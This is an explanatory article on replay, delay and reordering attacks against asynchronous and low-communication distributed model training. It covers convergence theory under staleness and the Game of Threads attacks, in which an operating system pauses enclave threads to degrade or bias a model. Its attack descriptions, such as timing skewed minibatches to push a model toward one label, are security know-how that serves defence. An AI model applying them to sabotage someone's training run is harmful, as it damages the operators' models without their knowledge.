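# Replay, delay and reordering attacks on asynchronous and low-communication training

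## What are replay, delay and reordering attacks on training?

Replay, delay and reordering attacks damage a machine-learning model while several computers are training it together. The attacker changes when real participants' messages reach the shared model, in what order, or how many times, but does not forge any messages. Training methods built to cope with slow links are exposed to these attacks because they accept late messages.

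Suppose that four sites in different parts of a country train one language model. Each site encrypts its messages to a central server and attaches a code that proves who sent them. An attacker who controls a router on one site's link, but has no keys, delays a single message by an hour. The message still decrypts correctly and its code is valid, so the server applies its contents. By then the other three sites have changed the model, and the contents are based on an outdated version. This attack is hypothetical, but *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

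### How several machines train one model

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce a measure of error called the loss. The gradient of the loss points in the direction in which the error rises fastest, so the training program takes a small step the opposite way. Ordinary gradient descent reads the whole dataset before each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one randomly chosen example, as Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues (2022) explain in *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning*, or in practice from a small batch. If x(t) stands for the parameters after t changes, g for the estimated gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step, then each step is

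x(t+1) = x(t) − η g(x(t)).

Each worker (a single machine or a whole site) keeps a full copy of the model and trains on its own part of the data. It sends updates to a server, which uses them to change the shared model and sends the result back. An update may be a gradient, a difference between two sets of parameters, or the parameters themselves. Each numbered state of the shared model is called a model version.

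In synchronous training, the server waits for all workers to send gradients computed on the same model version, averages them and takes one step, so every step takes as long as the slowest worker. In asynchronous training, the server applies each update on arrival and returns the new version to the worker that sent it. *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this design for federated learning, in which participants train a common model without handing over their data. Fast workers no longer wait for slow ones, but a worker may compute its update on a version that others have since changed.

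Staleness, written τ, is the number of changes the shared model has undergone between the version an update was computed on and the moment the server applies it. The asynchronous rule is therefore

x(t+1) = x(t) − η g(x(t−τ)).

With τ = 0 this is ordinary SGD. A model with a single parameter shows what a larger τ can do. Let the loss be x²/2, so that the gradient equals x and the best value is 0, and let η be 0.5. Three fresh steps from x = 8 lead to 4, 2 and 1. Then an update arrives from a worker that computed its gradient at x = 8. The server subtracts half of 8 and lands at −3, three times as far from the best value as before. A fresh gradient would have taken it to 0.5. Real runs have many parameters and usually take much smaller steps. Some staleness is normal in all asynchronous training, and convergence theory gives limits on how much staleness a run can tolerate.

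Staleness counts changes to the model, so an hour's delay adds more of it in runs where the model changes more often. In INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, workers computed alone for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronising, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). If four sites each sent an update every 45 minutes, but asynchronously and in turn, an undisturbed update would have a staleness of 3, because each of the other sites would deliver one while the fourth was computing. Holding that update for an hour would let in about four more and raise τ to 7. If each site sent a gradient every second instead, the same delay would add more than 10,000. In the basic algorithm that Gao and colleagues set out, the delayed site would also stand idle for the hour, because a worker receives its next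 model version only after the server has its update.

### DiLoCo

DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training, is meant for links too slow to carry a gradient at every step. In the version that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *DiLoCo*, each worker starts from the shared parameters and takes several hundred steps on its own share of the data without communicating. It then sends its outer gradient, which is the parameters it started from minus the parameters it reached. A second optimiser updates the shared model using the average of the workers' outer gradients. With eight workers and 500 local steps between exchanges, the method performed as well as fully synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. The main run had 128 exchanges, so each message carried almost 1% of a worker's total contribution. This version waited for every worker before updating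 the shared model. A later version, which Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) describe in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, goes ahead once a minimum number of workers, the quorum, has reported, and leaves late workers out of that step.

### The three attacks

A replay attack resends a once-valid update. In the one-parameter example, the server may already have used the gradient from x = 8 to reach 4. If a copy of that gradient arrives when the model is at 1, the model again ends up at −3, and the same data has counted twice.

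A delay attack holds back a valid update without changing it, either temporarily or, in the extreme case, permanently by dropping it. Engineers have studied these attacks for years in clock synchronisation, where a late message can set a clock wrong. In *Security Requirements of Time Protocols in Packet Switched Networks*, Mizrahi (2014) distinguishes delay from replay by whether a packet arrives only once or may arrive more than once.

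A reordering attack delivers valid updates in an order that the attacker chooses. On a single link, the attacker can do this with delay alone, by holding one message until the next has passed. Plain SGD only subtracts updates, so swapping two gradients that have already been computed leaves the same total. The order still matters because other workers fetch the model between the two updates and compute new gradients on it. *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021) reports a related effect for training data, where changing only the order of the data during the tenth pass through the dataset left performance 3% lower at the hundredth. That attacker controlled the data feed, not the arrival of updates, so the result is only an analogy for reordering updates.

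Papers use these names differently. In the "delay attack" in *SENTINEL* (2026), a compromised worker submits its own values from some steps earlier. In the "delayed-gradient attack" in *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020), dishonest workers send gradients that are 1,000 iterations old. Both are closer to replay, because the worker sends old content in a new message rather than holding a message back. The 2020 researchers did not consider their attack very strong, because an old gradient is still partly correct, but all the earlier defences in their comparison lost significant performance under it. They attributed this to defences that follow one worker's gradient at each step and sometimes pick a dishonest worker's.

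### Authenticity and freshness

Encryption and signatures do not prevent these attacks because they establish only authenticity, meaning that the message came from the stated sender and nobody altered it on the way. They do not establish that the message is fresh, meaning new and part of the current round of training. A signature depends on the message's contents and a key, and neither changes while the message sits in a router's memory, so a signature that passes the check now will also pass in an hour.

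To judge whether a message is fresh, the server needs a value that advances, such as a counter or round number. Mizrahi notes that common secure channels typically give packets increasing sequence numbers, which let the receiver reject copies of packets it has already seen. These numbers do not reveal a delayed message if the attacker also holds back everything sent after it on the same connection, because the server has not seen the message before and it still carries the number the server expects next.

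A dishonest worker can get past both checks by labeling last week's gradient with today's round and signing the message with its own valid key. The message is authentic and new, but the gradient in it is old.

### Three attacker positions

An attacker's options depend on their position in the network. In a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, Richardson (2020) lists the powers of someone who forwards another party's packets: to view them, to forward or drop them selectively, to modify them and to insert more. Encryption hides the packets' contents and authentication lets the receiver reject altered or invented packets, but the attacker can still choose which packets to forward or drop. Mizrahi similarly finds, in a threat analysis for clock protocols, that once a protocol is secured, an attacker needs keys or access to a trusted part of the network to replay packets, while an outsider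 on the path can still delay and remove them.

| Position | Replay | Delay | Reordering | Out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-path attacker without keys | Can copy and resend messages, but a channel with sequence numbers rejects the copies | Can hold or drop anything on the link | Can hold one message while others pass, where the channel tolerates it | Reading or altering contents |
| Compromised worker that signs its own messages | Can send old content under a new signature | Can withhold its own updates | Can choose the order of its own updates | Other workers' messages |
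| Compromised host or relay that schedules or stores messages | Can resend stored updates after the channel's checks | Can hold updates from every worker it serves | Can choose the order across those workers | Signing as a worker, if the keys are elsewhere |

The on-path attacker has to work out which packets to hold. Mizrahi points out that encryption makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because packet sizes and sending rates stay visible. An outer gradient from a large model would be easy to spot because it would appear as a long burst of traffic after many minutes of near silence. Holding packets for an hour would usually break the connection, and the attacker would then also have to block the sender's retries. At the server, a delay attack produces the same symptoms as an ordinary timing fault, where a component reacts too early or too late, or an omission fault, where it fails to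 respond at all. Bouhata and colleagues list both among the standard fault types.

A compromised worker is known as a Byzantine worker, a participant that may behave in any way, through malice or malfunction. It can also flood the server with so many updates that it dominates the shared model. Asynchronous SGD is vulnerable to this because it applies each update on arrival, which lets fast workers dominate even without an attack, as Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues (2026) observe in *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling*. Most security research on asynchronous training considers Byzantine workers but concentrates on false content. Gao and colleagues, for example, test ten kinds of poisoning attack, and their threat model covers corrupted data and altered updates but not an outsider who controls timing.

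The host or relay is the most powerful position for an attack on order because it handles messages from several workers. It may be a machine that queues updates or a storage service from which the server collects them. A secure channel that ends at the relay does not protect updates beyond that point. Unless the workers also sign each update for the server to verify, an attacker who compromises the relay can rewrite the contents too, and then has little need for replay or delay.

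### What an attacker might want

An attacker's simplest aim is to slow the run. In synchronous training, one delayed update makes every worker wait, and even ordinary differences in speed waste time. Douillard, Rush and colleagues trained on eight workers with two generations of chips. When all eight had to report, the machines spent 84% of their time on useful steps, compared with 100% when only one had to. That test involved no attacker, but someone who held up one worker could choose how long the others waited.

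An attacker may instead want a model that makes more mistakes of every kind. Stale or repeated updates could cause this by pushing the parameters in directions that no longer help, as in the one-parameter example. An attacker may also want a biased model, and the damage is then much harder to notice because performance falls on one chosen subject and stays about the same elsewhere.

*Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Severi, Jagielski and colleagues, 2022) gives direct evidence that an attacker without keys can bias a model by dropping updates. The simulated attacker could see which workers took part in each round but could not read their encrypted updates. It joined the run as an ordinary participant, so it received each new version of the shared model. For 30 rounds, the attacker measured whether the model had improved on one chosen class of data and credited any improvement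 to every worker present in that round. It then dropped all further updates from the workers with the best scores. On a task of sorting articles into 14 categories, removing five workers this way cut accuracy on the chosen class from 53% to 6%, while removing five at random left it at 54%. Overall accuracy fell by only about 1% on average across the tests with encryption, so an operator who watched only that figure would have had little reason for alarm. The tests used small models trained in synchronous rounds, which is very different from training a language model across data centres.

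Finally, the attacker may want to exclude one site's data. Each DiLoCo worker trains on its own share of the data, so if the system skips late workers, an attacker who delays a site's messages every time can keep that site's data out of training while the run continues at full speed. How much the model loses depends on how the operators divided the data. In most of their experiments, Douillard and colleagues grouped similar texts together and gave each worker a different kind. With that arrangement, excluding a site would remove most of one kind of text instead of a little of every kind. Severi and colleagues suggest that a government or company that controls a regional network could use this attack to censor a word-prediction model in a minority language.

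## How much delay can training absorb?

A stale gradient usually still helps, because the gradient of most losses changes gradually as the parameters move. The formal name for this property is smoothness. A loss f is L-smooth if, for any two settings x and y of the parameters,

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖,

where ∇f is the exact gradient, ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and the constant L limits how sharply the loss can curve. If a worker computed its gradient at x(t−τ) and the server applies it at x(t), staleness has added an error of at most L times the distance the model has moved in between. When no single change moves the model further than η, the error is at most Lητ, a bound that Shah and Sun (2026) use in *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* to argue that gradients become less reliable with age. Age matters only through distance, however. A few large steps early in training can spoil a gradient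 that hundreds of small steps would leave usable.

*Asynchronous Stochastic Optimization Robust to Arbitrary Delays* (Cohen, Daniely and colleagues, 2021) builds an algorithm called Picky SGD on this fact. The server applies a gradient, whatever its age, only if the model has moved at most r/(2L) from the version the worker used, where r is the gradient length at which training counts as finished. Until training finishes, gradients are longer than r, so the error from staleness is less than half the current gradient's length. The stale gradient therefore points within 30 degrees of the current one, and a small enough step using it still reduces the loss on average. The method adds traffic because each worker must return the parameters it started from as well as its gradient.

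Measurements on real models are consistent with this. *Toward Understanding the Impact of Staleness in Distributed Machine Learning* (2018) reports that current and earlier gradients pointed in similar directions through most of training, especially when staleness was low. A gradient from a small batch is already inaccurate, so Lian, Huang and colleagues (2015) argue in *Asynchronous Parallel Stochastic Gradient for Nonconvex Optimization* that staleness does little harm as long as the error it adds is small compared with the sampling error.

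### One parameter and a constant delay

The one-parameter model shows where this tolerance ends. Let the loss be hx²/2, where h is the curvature, so that the gradient is hx. If every update has the same staleness τ, the parameter follows

x(t+1) = x(t) − a x(t−τ),

where a is the learning rate times the curvature. Trying a solution of the form x(t) = λᵗ gives a = λ^τ(1 − λ). The parameter settles at 0 if every λ that solves this equation, including the complex ones, has a size below 1. For small positive a they all do. As a grows, the first pair of solutions reaches size 1 at an angle of π/(2τ+1), and the size of 1 − λ is then 2 sin(π/(2(2τ+1))). The recursion is therefore stable when

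0 < a < 2 sin(π/(2(2τ+1))).

| Staleness τ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on a | 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.445 | 0.209 | 0.0156 |

With a = 0.5, training is stable at a delay of 2 but diverges at a delay of 3. Suppose the parameter and all its earlier versions start at 8. With a delay of 2, the parameter swings to −6, then 4.5, then −3.25, and continues to shrink toward zero. With a delay of 3, it swings to −10, then 12, then −14.25, and keeps growing. Four sites that report in turn have a delay of 3 even without an attack, so they would diverge at a = 0.5. For long delays, the limit on a is close to π/(2τ+1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the learning rate a run can use.

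A single late update does much less damage. In the earlier example with a = 0.5, one late gradient moved the parameter from 1 to −3, but three fresh steps would bring it back to −0.375. To cause divergence in this model, an attacker has to keep the whole run stale, which is difficult with delay alone. In the basic asynchronous algorithm, each of M workers has one gradient in progress. Each delivery changes the model once and makes the other M − 1 gradients one change older. The average staleness, counting gradients still in progress, is therefore about M − 1 however the attacker times the messages. For example, holding back one of four sites makes that site's update very stale, but the staleness of the other three falls from 3 to 2. *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning* (Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi, 2022) relies heavily on this link between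 the average delay and the number of active workers.

Flooding shifts staleness onto the honest workers' gradients. If one worker sends 1,000 updates while the others compute one each, the honest gradients arrive about 1,000 changes old. The average delay stays low only because the flooding worker's own gradients are nearly fresh. Otsuka and colleagues point out that flooding can make delays arbitrarily large, whereas earlier theory on Byzantine workers mostly assumed a known limit on delay.

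### From the largest delay to the average

Convergence theorems bound the number of changes a run needs to reach a given accuracy. One of the earliest for modern asynchronous SGD comes from Niu, Recht and colleagues (2011), whose *HOGWILD!* has several processors write to one shared set of parameters without locks. They assume that the lag never exceeds τ, that gradients have bounded length and that the loss is strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. The number of changes in their bound grows in proportion to

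1 + 6ρτ + 6Ωτ²√Δ.

Here Ω is the largest number of parameters that one training example touches, Δ is the largest share of examples that touch any one parameter, and ρ is the largest share that overlaps with any one example. When each example touches few parameters, Δ and ρ are tiny and the τ² term has little effect on the bound. In a dense neural network, every example can touch every parameter, so Δ and ρ are 1 and the bound is weak.

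Lian and colleagues didn't assume convexity or sparsity, but they still assumed that the delay is at most T. In their result, the delay stops affecting the convergence rate once the number of updates exceeds a constant times (T+1)². In the earlier case of four sites that each send a gradient every second, holding one message for an hour multiplies this threshold by over six million. Reaching the threshold is sufficient but not necessary, so a run that falls short of it won't necessarily fail.

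*Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) also criticizes the use of worst-case delays. In its example, one worker takes a microsecond to compute a gradient and another takes a second. The slow worker's gradients are a million updates old, but 99.9999% of the steps use gradients with no delay. The rare slow updates still make a bound based on the largest delay a million times worse.

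Their proof avoids the problem by comparing the real run with an imaginary one in which the server applies each gradient as soon as a worker starts computing it. The two runs differ only by the gradients still in progress, of which there are at most M − 1 with M workers. If the learning rate is a constant γ and no gradient is longer than G, the runs stay within (M − 1)γG of each other, however late those gradients arrive. For convex losses, the error after K updates is at most 3GB√M/√K, where B bounds the initial distance from the best parameters, so the bound depends on the number of workers but not on the delay.

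Without a limit on gradient length, the server needs to shrink its steps for late updates. Mishchenko and colleagues cap the step at 1/(4Lτ), counting a fresh gradient as τ = 1, and again obtain a bound that depends on M alone. Koloskova and colleagues reached similar results independently. To bring the average squared gradient length down to ε with a constant learning rate, they need a number of changes of order

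σ²/ε² + √(τ_avg τ_max)/ε,

where σ² measures the noise in the gradients. In the four-site example, the square root turns a largest delay of about 10,000 into a factor of about 200. If the server shrinks or drops late updates, τ_avg alone replaces the square root. Cohen and colleagues had already obtained an average-delay bound for Picky SGD in 2021. They also show why dropping late updates need not waste much work: at most half of all updates can be more than twice as late as the average.

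Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik (2025) turned dropping into an explicit rule in *Ringmaster ASGD*. The server discards any gradient whose staleness has reached a threshold R and sends the worker the current model to start again. Enough changes, in their analysis, are

8RLΔ₀/ε + 16σ²LΔ₀/ε²,

where Δ₀ is the gap between the starting loss and a lower limit on the loss. The first term is the cost of delay and the second the cost of noise. They set R to σ²/ε, rounded up, which makes the delay term about half the noise term. With that choice the total running time matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor, even if workers speed up, slow down or go offline.

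Their threshold implies that training can absorb a delay of roughly σ²/ε changes if the learning rate is small enough. Noisy gradients already force the server to take small steps, and small steps make delay less harmful. At R = 100, their learning rate keeps a at or below 0.0025 in the one-parameter model, about a sixth of the 0.0156 stability limit for a constant delay of 100.

This estimate is hard to use on a large language model because nobody knows σ², L or a meaningful ε in advance. It also covers only plain SGD. DiLoCo's outer optimiser uses momentum, a running average of past updates, and each of its updates contains many local steps. In that setting, a staleness of 8 can be far too much, as Shah and Sun found in a test with a one-billion-parameter model.

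### Arbitrary delays and adversarial delays

Cohen and colleagues write that their delays are arbitrary, "possibly chosen by an adversary", but they assume that the delays are independent of the randomness in the gradients. A footnote compares the delays to a sequence that an "oblivious adversary" fixes before training starts. A real attacker can watch the run and choose delays in response, so a theorem for arbitrary delays may not cover an attack.

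Whether training can absorb a delay depends partly on whether the delay can depend on a gradient's content. Suppose half the training examples pull a parameter towards 1 and the other half pull it equally hard towards −1, so the best value is 0. An attacker who can read updates delays those that pull towards −1. If the server gives late updates a quarter of the normal weight, the parameter settles near 0.6, and if it discards them, the parameter settles near 1. In both cases, every update is genuine and the server follows its rule correctly.

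Even without an attacker, a gradient's delay can depend on the training data. Long text sequences take longer to process, so their gradients arrive later. Dahan, Reshef and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD* that shrinking or discarding late gradients therefore biases the model towards short sequences. They prove that training using momentum with a fixed learning rate converges under data-dependent delays, assuming bounded gradients.

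How much delay training can absorb also depends on whether all workers draw from the same data distribution. If they do, the run loses some computing power when a site is delayed but no information, because other sites supply similar examples.

| Result | What the bound depends on | May delay depend on content? | Must workers share one data distribution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Square of the largest delay | Not addressed | Yes |
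| Lian and colleagues | Square of the largest delay | No, samples must be independent in the order of application | Yes |
| Cohen and colleagues | Average delay | No | Yes |
| Mishchenko and colleagues, fixed rate | Number of workers and gradient length | Yes | Yes |
| Mishchenko and colleagues, rate adapted to delay | Number of workers | No | No, but an error remains |
| Koloskova and colleagues, fixed rate | Average and largest delay, or average delay and gradient length | Yes with bounded gradients, according to Dahan and colleagues | No, if the server picks workers at random |
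| Koloskova and colleagues, rate adapted to delay | Average delay | No | Yes |
| Maranjyan and colleagues | Threshold R | No, worker speeds must not depend on the samples | Yes |
| Dahan and colleagues | Number of workers and gradient length | Yes | Yes |

An attacker who chooses which updates to delay based on their content needs a compromised host or relay that handles updates unencrypted. Even then, fixed-rate training has some protection. In the imaginary run of Mishchenko and colleagues, each gradient counts from the moment a worker starts computing it, before the attacker has seen it. Delays can hide at most M − 1 gradients at a time and do not change the weight of any that arrive. This protection depends on each worker waiting until its update gets through. If the system instead sends the worker a new model after an update is lost, the attacker can discard any number of unwelcome gradients.

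The theorem also depends heavily on the assumption of bounded gradients. Koloskova and colleagues consider this assumption unrealistic in many cases, because the true bound is often so large that the theorem guarantees little. Many federated systems enforce a bound by clipping gradients to a maximum length, but Koloskova and colleagues offer no proof for the clipped version.

An attacker can delay the same site every time without decrypting anything, provided they know which link belongs to which site. Mishchenko and colleagues describe an extreme case where one worker holds all the useful data and the others' losses are zero everywhere. If that worker gets only one update through, no algorithm of this kind can do well. When the workers' data differ less, their bound has the same form as before plus a term ζ², where ζ limits how far any worker's average gradient lies from the overall average.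 More training does not remove this term. It is small if the operators split one large dataset at random, and can be large if each site holds a different kind of text.

Ringmaster ASGD discards updates delayed past a threshold R, so an attacker who holds every update from a site past R removes that site from training. The guarantee still holds because Maranjyan and colleagues assume that all workers draw on the same data, and they present it as an advantage that the method can ignore a very slow worker. They left data that differs between workers to future work, and *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data* (2026) addresses that case.

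When data differ between sites, Koloskova and colleagues have the server send each new task to a site chosen at random, whether or not it is busy. Slow sites therefore receive as many tasks as fast ones, and their tasks queue up. Koloskova and colleagues don't adapt the learning rate to delay in this setting, because that would favour fast sites and lead to the wrong model. Their bound still contains each site's average delay multiplied by how unusual its data are, so an attacker does most harm by delaying the site with the most unusual data. Blocking a site completely would eventually stop the run, because every task would end up stuck there. With four sites and one task in progress at each, every completed update has a one-in-four chance of sending the next task to the blocked site, so all four tasks would be stuck after an average of twelve more updates.

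### A scheduler that tries to slow training

Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov (2018) study a hostile scheduler in *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory*. Several threads serve as workers and update one model in a computer's memory. The scheduler decides which thread acts next and can see the threads' random choices, including which examples they have drawn.

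Their lower bound uses two threads and the loss x²/2. Both threads compute a gradient at x(0). The scheduler pauses one of them while the other makes τ fresh changes, then lets the paused thread apply its old gradient. Without noise, the result is

x(τ+1) = ((1 − a)^τ − a) x(0).

With x(0) = 8, a = 0.5 and τ = 3, this formula gives −3, as in the earlier example. As τ grows, the first term vanishes and the parameter ends near −a x(0), no matter how much progress the other thread had made. Repeating the cycle doesn't make this model diverge as long as a is below 1, but each cycle shrinks the error only to about a times its previous size. For a fixed learning rate and long enough delays, the slowdown is proportional to τ.

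The learning rate determines how long the attacker must delay a gradient to do harm. With a = 0.01, a delay of 100 steps does no harm, and the late gradient starts to set the run back only after about 530 steps. With a delay of 5,000 steps, each cycle makes as much progress as about 460 steps without the attack, so training runs about eleven times slower.

Although the scheduler can see everything, this strategy follows a fixed timetable and ignores the gradients' contents. An on-path attacker could impose nearly the same schedule on two workers by repeatedly holding back one worker's encrypted messages. Delays that don't depend on content can therefore still do serious harm when the server keeps a fixed learning rate.

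Alistarh and colleagues also prove an upper bound for strongly convex losses. If the learning rate is small enough for the largest expected delay, the slowdown is at most of order √(τ_max n), where n is the number of threads, even against a scheduler that sees the threads' random choices. For two threads and a delay of 5,000, the square root is 100. This is consistent with the lower bound, which requires a longer delay than the upper bound allows at the same learning rate.

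The upper bound guarantees only that the model comes close to the best parameters at some point. A late gradient can later push it away. To keep it close, Alistarh and colleagues divide training into epochs, halve the learning rate after each one, and accept a gradient only during the epoch when a thread computed it. This rule is effectively a freshness check on the gradient itself, and they suggest enforcing it with a shared epoch counter.

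## What can an attacker do by holding updates back?

The harm an attacker does by holding an update back depends mainly on how the server handles the delay. If the server waits, the run loses time. If it carries on and applies the update late, the step may no longer suit the current model. If it never applies the update, the run loses what that worker learned from its data.

The scheduler that Alistarh and colleagues analysed could slow training in proportion to the delay it imposed. Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues showed in *Game of Threads* (2020) that an attacker with similar control over threads can also damage the finished model. Their attacker is the operating system of a rented server, and it does harm only by choosing when each thread runs.

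### An operating system that pauses threads

Suppose a customer trains a model on a rented server but doesn't trust the server's operator. The customer can put the training program in an enclave, a region of memory that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. The processor also gives the customer proof that the enclave started with the right code and data. With Intel's version, SGX, the operating system cannot change the parameters, and the program can check that nobody has altered the training data. But the operating system still pauses and resumes threads. In Hogwild-style training the threads don't wait for each other, so the final model depends partly on when each thread runs.

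The simplest attack exploits an outdated learning rate. Training programs usually lower the rate over time, because large steps make fast progress early and small steps let the model settle at the end. In the experiments of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, the rate started at 0.1 and fell to 0.01 at epoch 150 and 0.001 at epoch 250, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Each thread kept its own copy of the rate. The operating system can pause a thread before the first cut and resume it after the last. The thread then multiplies its gradient by 0.1 while the others use 0.001, so its step is 100 times too large.

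The one-parameter model shows why a step that was harmless early in training does damage at the end. Suppose x has reached its best value, 0, and sampling error makes the next gradient 1 instead of 0. A learning rate of 0.001 moves x to a distance of 0.001 from 0, and a rate of 0.1 moves it to a distance of 0.1. The loss is x²/2, so the larger step adds 10,000 times as much loss as the smaller one.

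This update can have a low staleness τ. If the operating system pauses the thread before it reads the shared parameters, the thread computes its gradient on the current model version after it wakes. Its staleness is then close to 0, so a server that discards updates above a staleness threshold would accept it.

### Steering the model towards one label

An oversized step alone makes the model worse in no particular direction. To push the model towards a particular label, the operating system also selects which examples are used to compute the step. A thread computes each gradient from a minibatch, a small random sample of the training data. By chance, some minibatches contain too many examples with the same label, and their gradients push the model towards predicting that label. The operating system waits until a thread draws such a minibatch, pauses the thread, and releases it at the end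 of training with its old learning rate.

The attack relies on minibatches with an unusually high share of one label, which are rare, but training draws many minibatches. The experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs divided equally among ten classes, so an average minibatch has 10% of each label. With minibatches of 64 images, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expected one or two in 200 epochs to have about 30% of a chosen label. Lowering the requirement to 28% raised the expected number to six.

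The operating system must also find out which images a thread has drawn, although it can't read the enclave's memory. The PyTorch program under attack chose its minibatches with a fixed, public random seed, so anyone could work out their contents in advance. If the seed is secret, the operating system can mark the memory pages that hold images of the chosen label as absent. Whenever a thread reads one of these images, the processor has to request the page from the operating system, which counts the requests. This works if the labels are public or if the attacker can tell which images share a label.

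After a thread applies a skewed minibatch, the next one it draws will probably be ordinary. To strengthen the bias, the attacker therefore has to pause several threads that each hold a skewed minibatch, then release them one after another.

### Many updates from the same old parameters

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues also designed an attack that works when every thread uses the current learning rate. Each malicious update is then as small as an honest one, so the attacker needs many that push the model in the same direction. But once training has converged, ordinary stale gradients point in different directions and largely cancel, and large numbers of them did not noticeably change the model's accuracy.

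The attacker therefore combines stale parameters with skewed minibatches in three steps:

1. After the last cut in the learning rate, pause each of N threads when it has drawn a minibatch skewed towards the chosen label but has not yet read the parameters.
2. Let all N threads read the same parameters and compute their gradients.
3. Let them apply the gradients one after another.

The threads all started from the same parameters, so their updates don't correct for how far the model has already moved, as they would if the threads ran in turn. If the gradients were identical, 100 updates at a rate of 0.001 would add up to one update at 0.1, the step a single thread with an old learning rate could make alone. Real gradients are only partly aligned, so the attacker may need many more updates.

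The staleness of these updates runs from 0 for the first to N − 1 for the last if no other thread changes the model in between. A server that rejected updates with a staleness of R or more would let only R of them through. R would have to be low enough to stop the attack but high enough to avoid discarding much honest work.

### What the experiments measured

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, with PyTorch's example Hogwild code until it classified more than 90% of the validation images correctly. They attacked it at epoch 350, long after the last cut in the learning rate. When the malicious updates used an old learning rate and ordinary minibatches, each one lowered accuracy further, and the attack could return the model to its untrained accuracy. ResNet-18 usually needed several such updates to collapse, while LeNet-5, a smaller network, needed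 fewer. The attacks also worked with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter.

For the attack with skewed minibatches, the researchers counted how often the model predicted the chosen label on validation images. An unbiased model would do so about 10% of the time. The table gives averages over ten runs for three labels, using degrees of skew the researchers expected in a real run.

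| Chosen label | One thread held back, minibatch of 32 with 40% chosen label | Two threads held back, minibatches of 64 with 30% chosen label | Four threads held back, minibatches of 128 with 20% chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 1 | 23.1% | 32.9% | 11.1% |
| Label 3 | 37.3% | 26.4% | 16.7% |
| Label 7 | 36.4% | 36.6% | 17.3% |

The researchers summarise the effect as a rise from about 10% to as much as 40%. A single thread reached 37.3%, but the result varied greatly with the label and the minibatch size. With minibatches of 128, the bias towards label 1 was barely visible even after four malicious updates. The two-thread setting needs two minibatches with a 30% skew, but only one or two are likely to occur, so an attacker would sometimes have too few.

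A bias this strong would be easy to notice. Only 10% of the validation images belong to any one class, so a model that predicts one label for 37.3% of them must mislabel at least 27.3%. Its accuracy is therefore at most 72.7%, down from more than 90% before the attack. A customer who tested the model before using it would see the drop but might not know what caused it.

The attack with stale parameters needed far more threads. The researchers used minibatches of 32 images and tested 100 to 1,000 threads when 20% or 30% of each minibatch had the chosen label. They tested only 20 to 50 threads when every image had that label, but such minibatches don't occur by chance in practice. Accuracy fell and the bias generally grew as they added threads. The attack would be hard to repeat in training across data centres, because a run with four sites and one update in progress at each gives the attacker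 only four updates to hold.

No experiment carried out the whole attack on a real model inside an enclave. To measure accuracy, the researchers loaded a converged model and applied the malicious updates directly in the program, without the operating system pausing any threads. They tested the enclave separately, using a C program on an SGX processor. A modified operating system recognised a skewed minibatch from the page requests, held the thread processing it until the others had finished, then released it. The C program copied the way the PyTorch code draws data but did not compute gradients or train a usable network. The code released with *Game of Threads* can run the learning-rate attacks on PyTorch under the operating system's control, but it can only simulate the attack with stale parameters.

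The malicious update also has to arrive after the honest ones. It makes the loss jump, but any honest updates that follow usually bring the loss down again. In the PyTorch program, the main process waits for all threads to finish before it saves the model. The operating system can let the honest threads finish, release the paused one, and terminate it right after its last malicious update. The program then saves the damaged model as the final result. A customer who resumed training from that model might repair it without learning of the attack.

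### Where the learning rate is kept

In many distributed systems, workers send plain gradients and the server multiplies them by the learning rate. This stops both attacks that depend on an old rate. The server multiplies a worker's gradient by the current rate of 0.001, however long the operating system has paused that worker. The attacker can't preserve an old rate by pausing the server, because that would stop the whole run. The attack with stale parameters still works, because it already uses the current rate.

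The protection is lost if workers scale their own updates. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues give the example of Chiron, a system for training in SGX enclaves, which left the learning rate with the workers to reduce the load on the server. They also warn that if several servers each keep a copy of the learning rate, an attacker might pause one server while the others continue.

An attacker on the network would also benefit if workers scaled their own gradients by the learning rate. If a worker multiplies its gradient by a rate of 0.1 before encrypting it, an on-path attacker could hold the message until the rate has fallen to 0.001. The server would then apply a step that is 100 times too large and based on old parameters. The attacker would need to keep the connection alive that long, and the server would have to accept such an old message.

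Another remedy for the learning-rate attacks is to make all threads wait for each other at the end of every epoch, so that no thread can keep using an old learning rate after the rate is cut. This loses some of the speed that asynchronous training is meant to provide, and it doesn't stop the stale-parameter attack, which needs only short pauses.

### Jamming the network

An attacker on the network can keep a computation's result from arriving, though it can't pause the computation halfway through. In *FLINT*, Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain (2026) compared how this affects synchronous and asynchronous training, using three clients connected through a 5G cell. Most of the paper is about inferring a client's type of model from unencrypted scheduling signals. The researchers then jammed selected clients' uplink, the radio link that carries updates towards the server.

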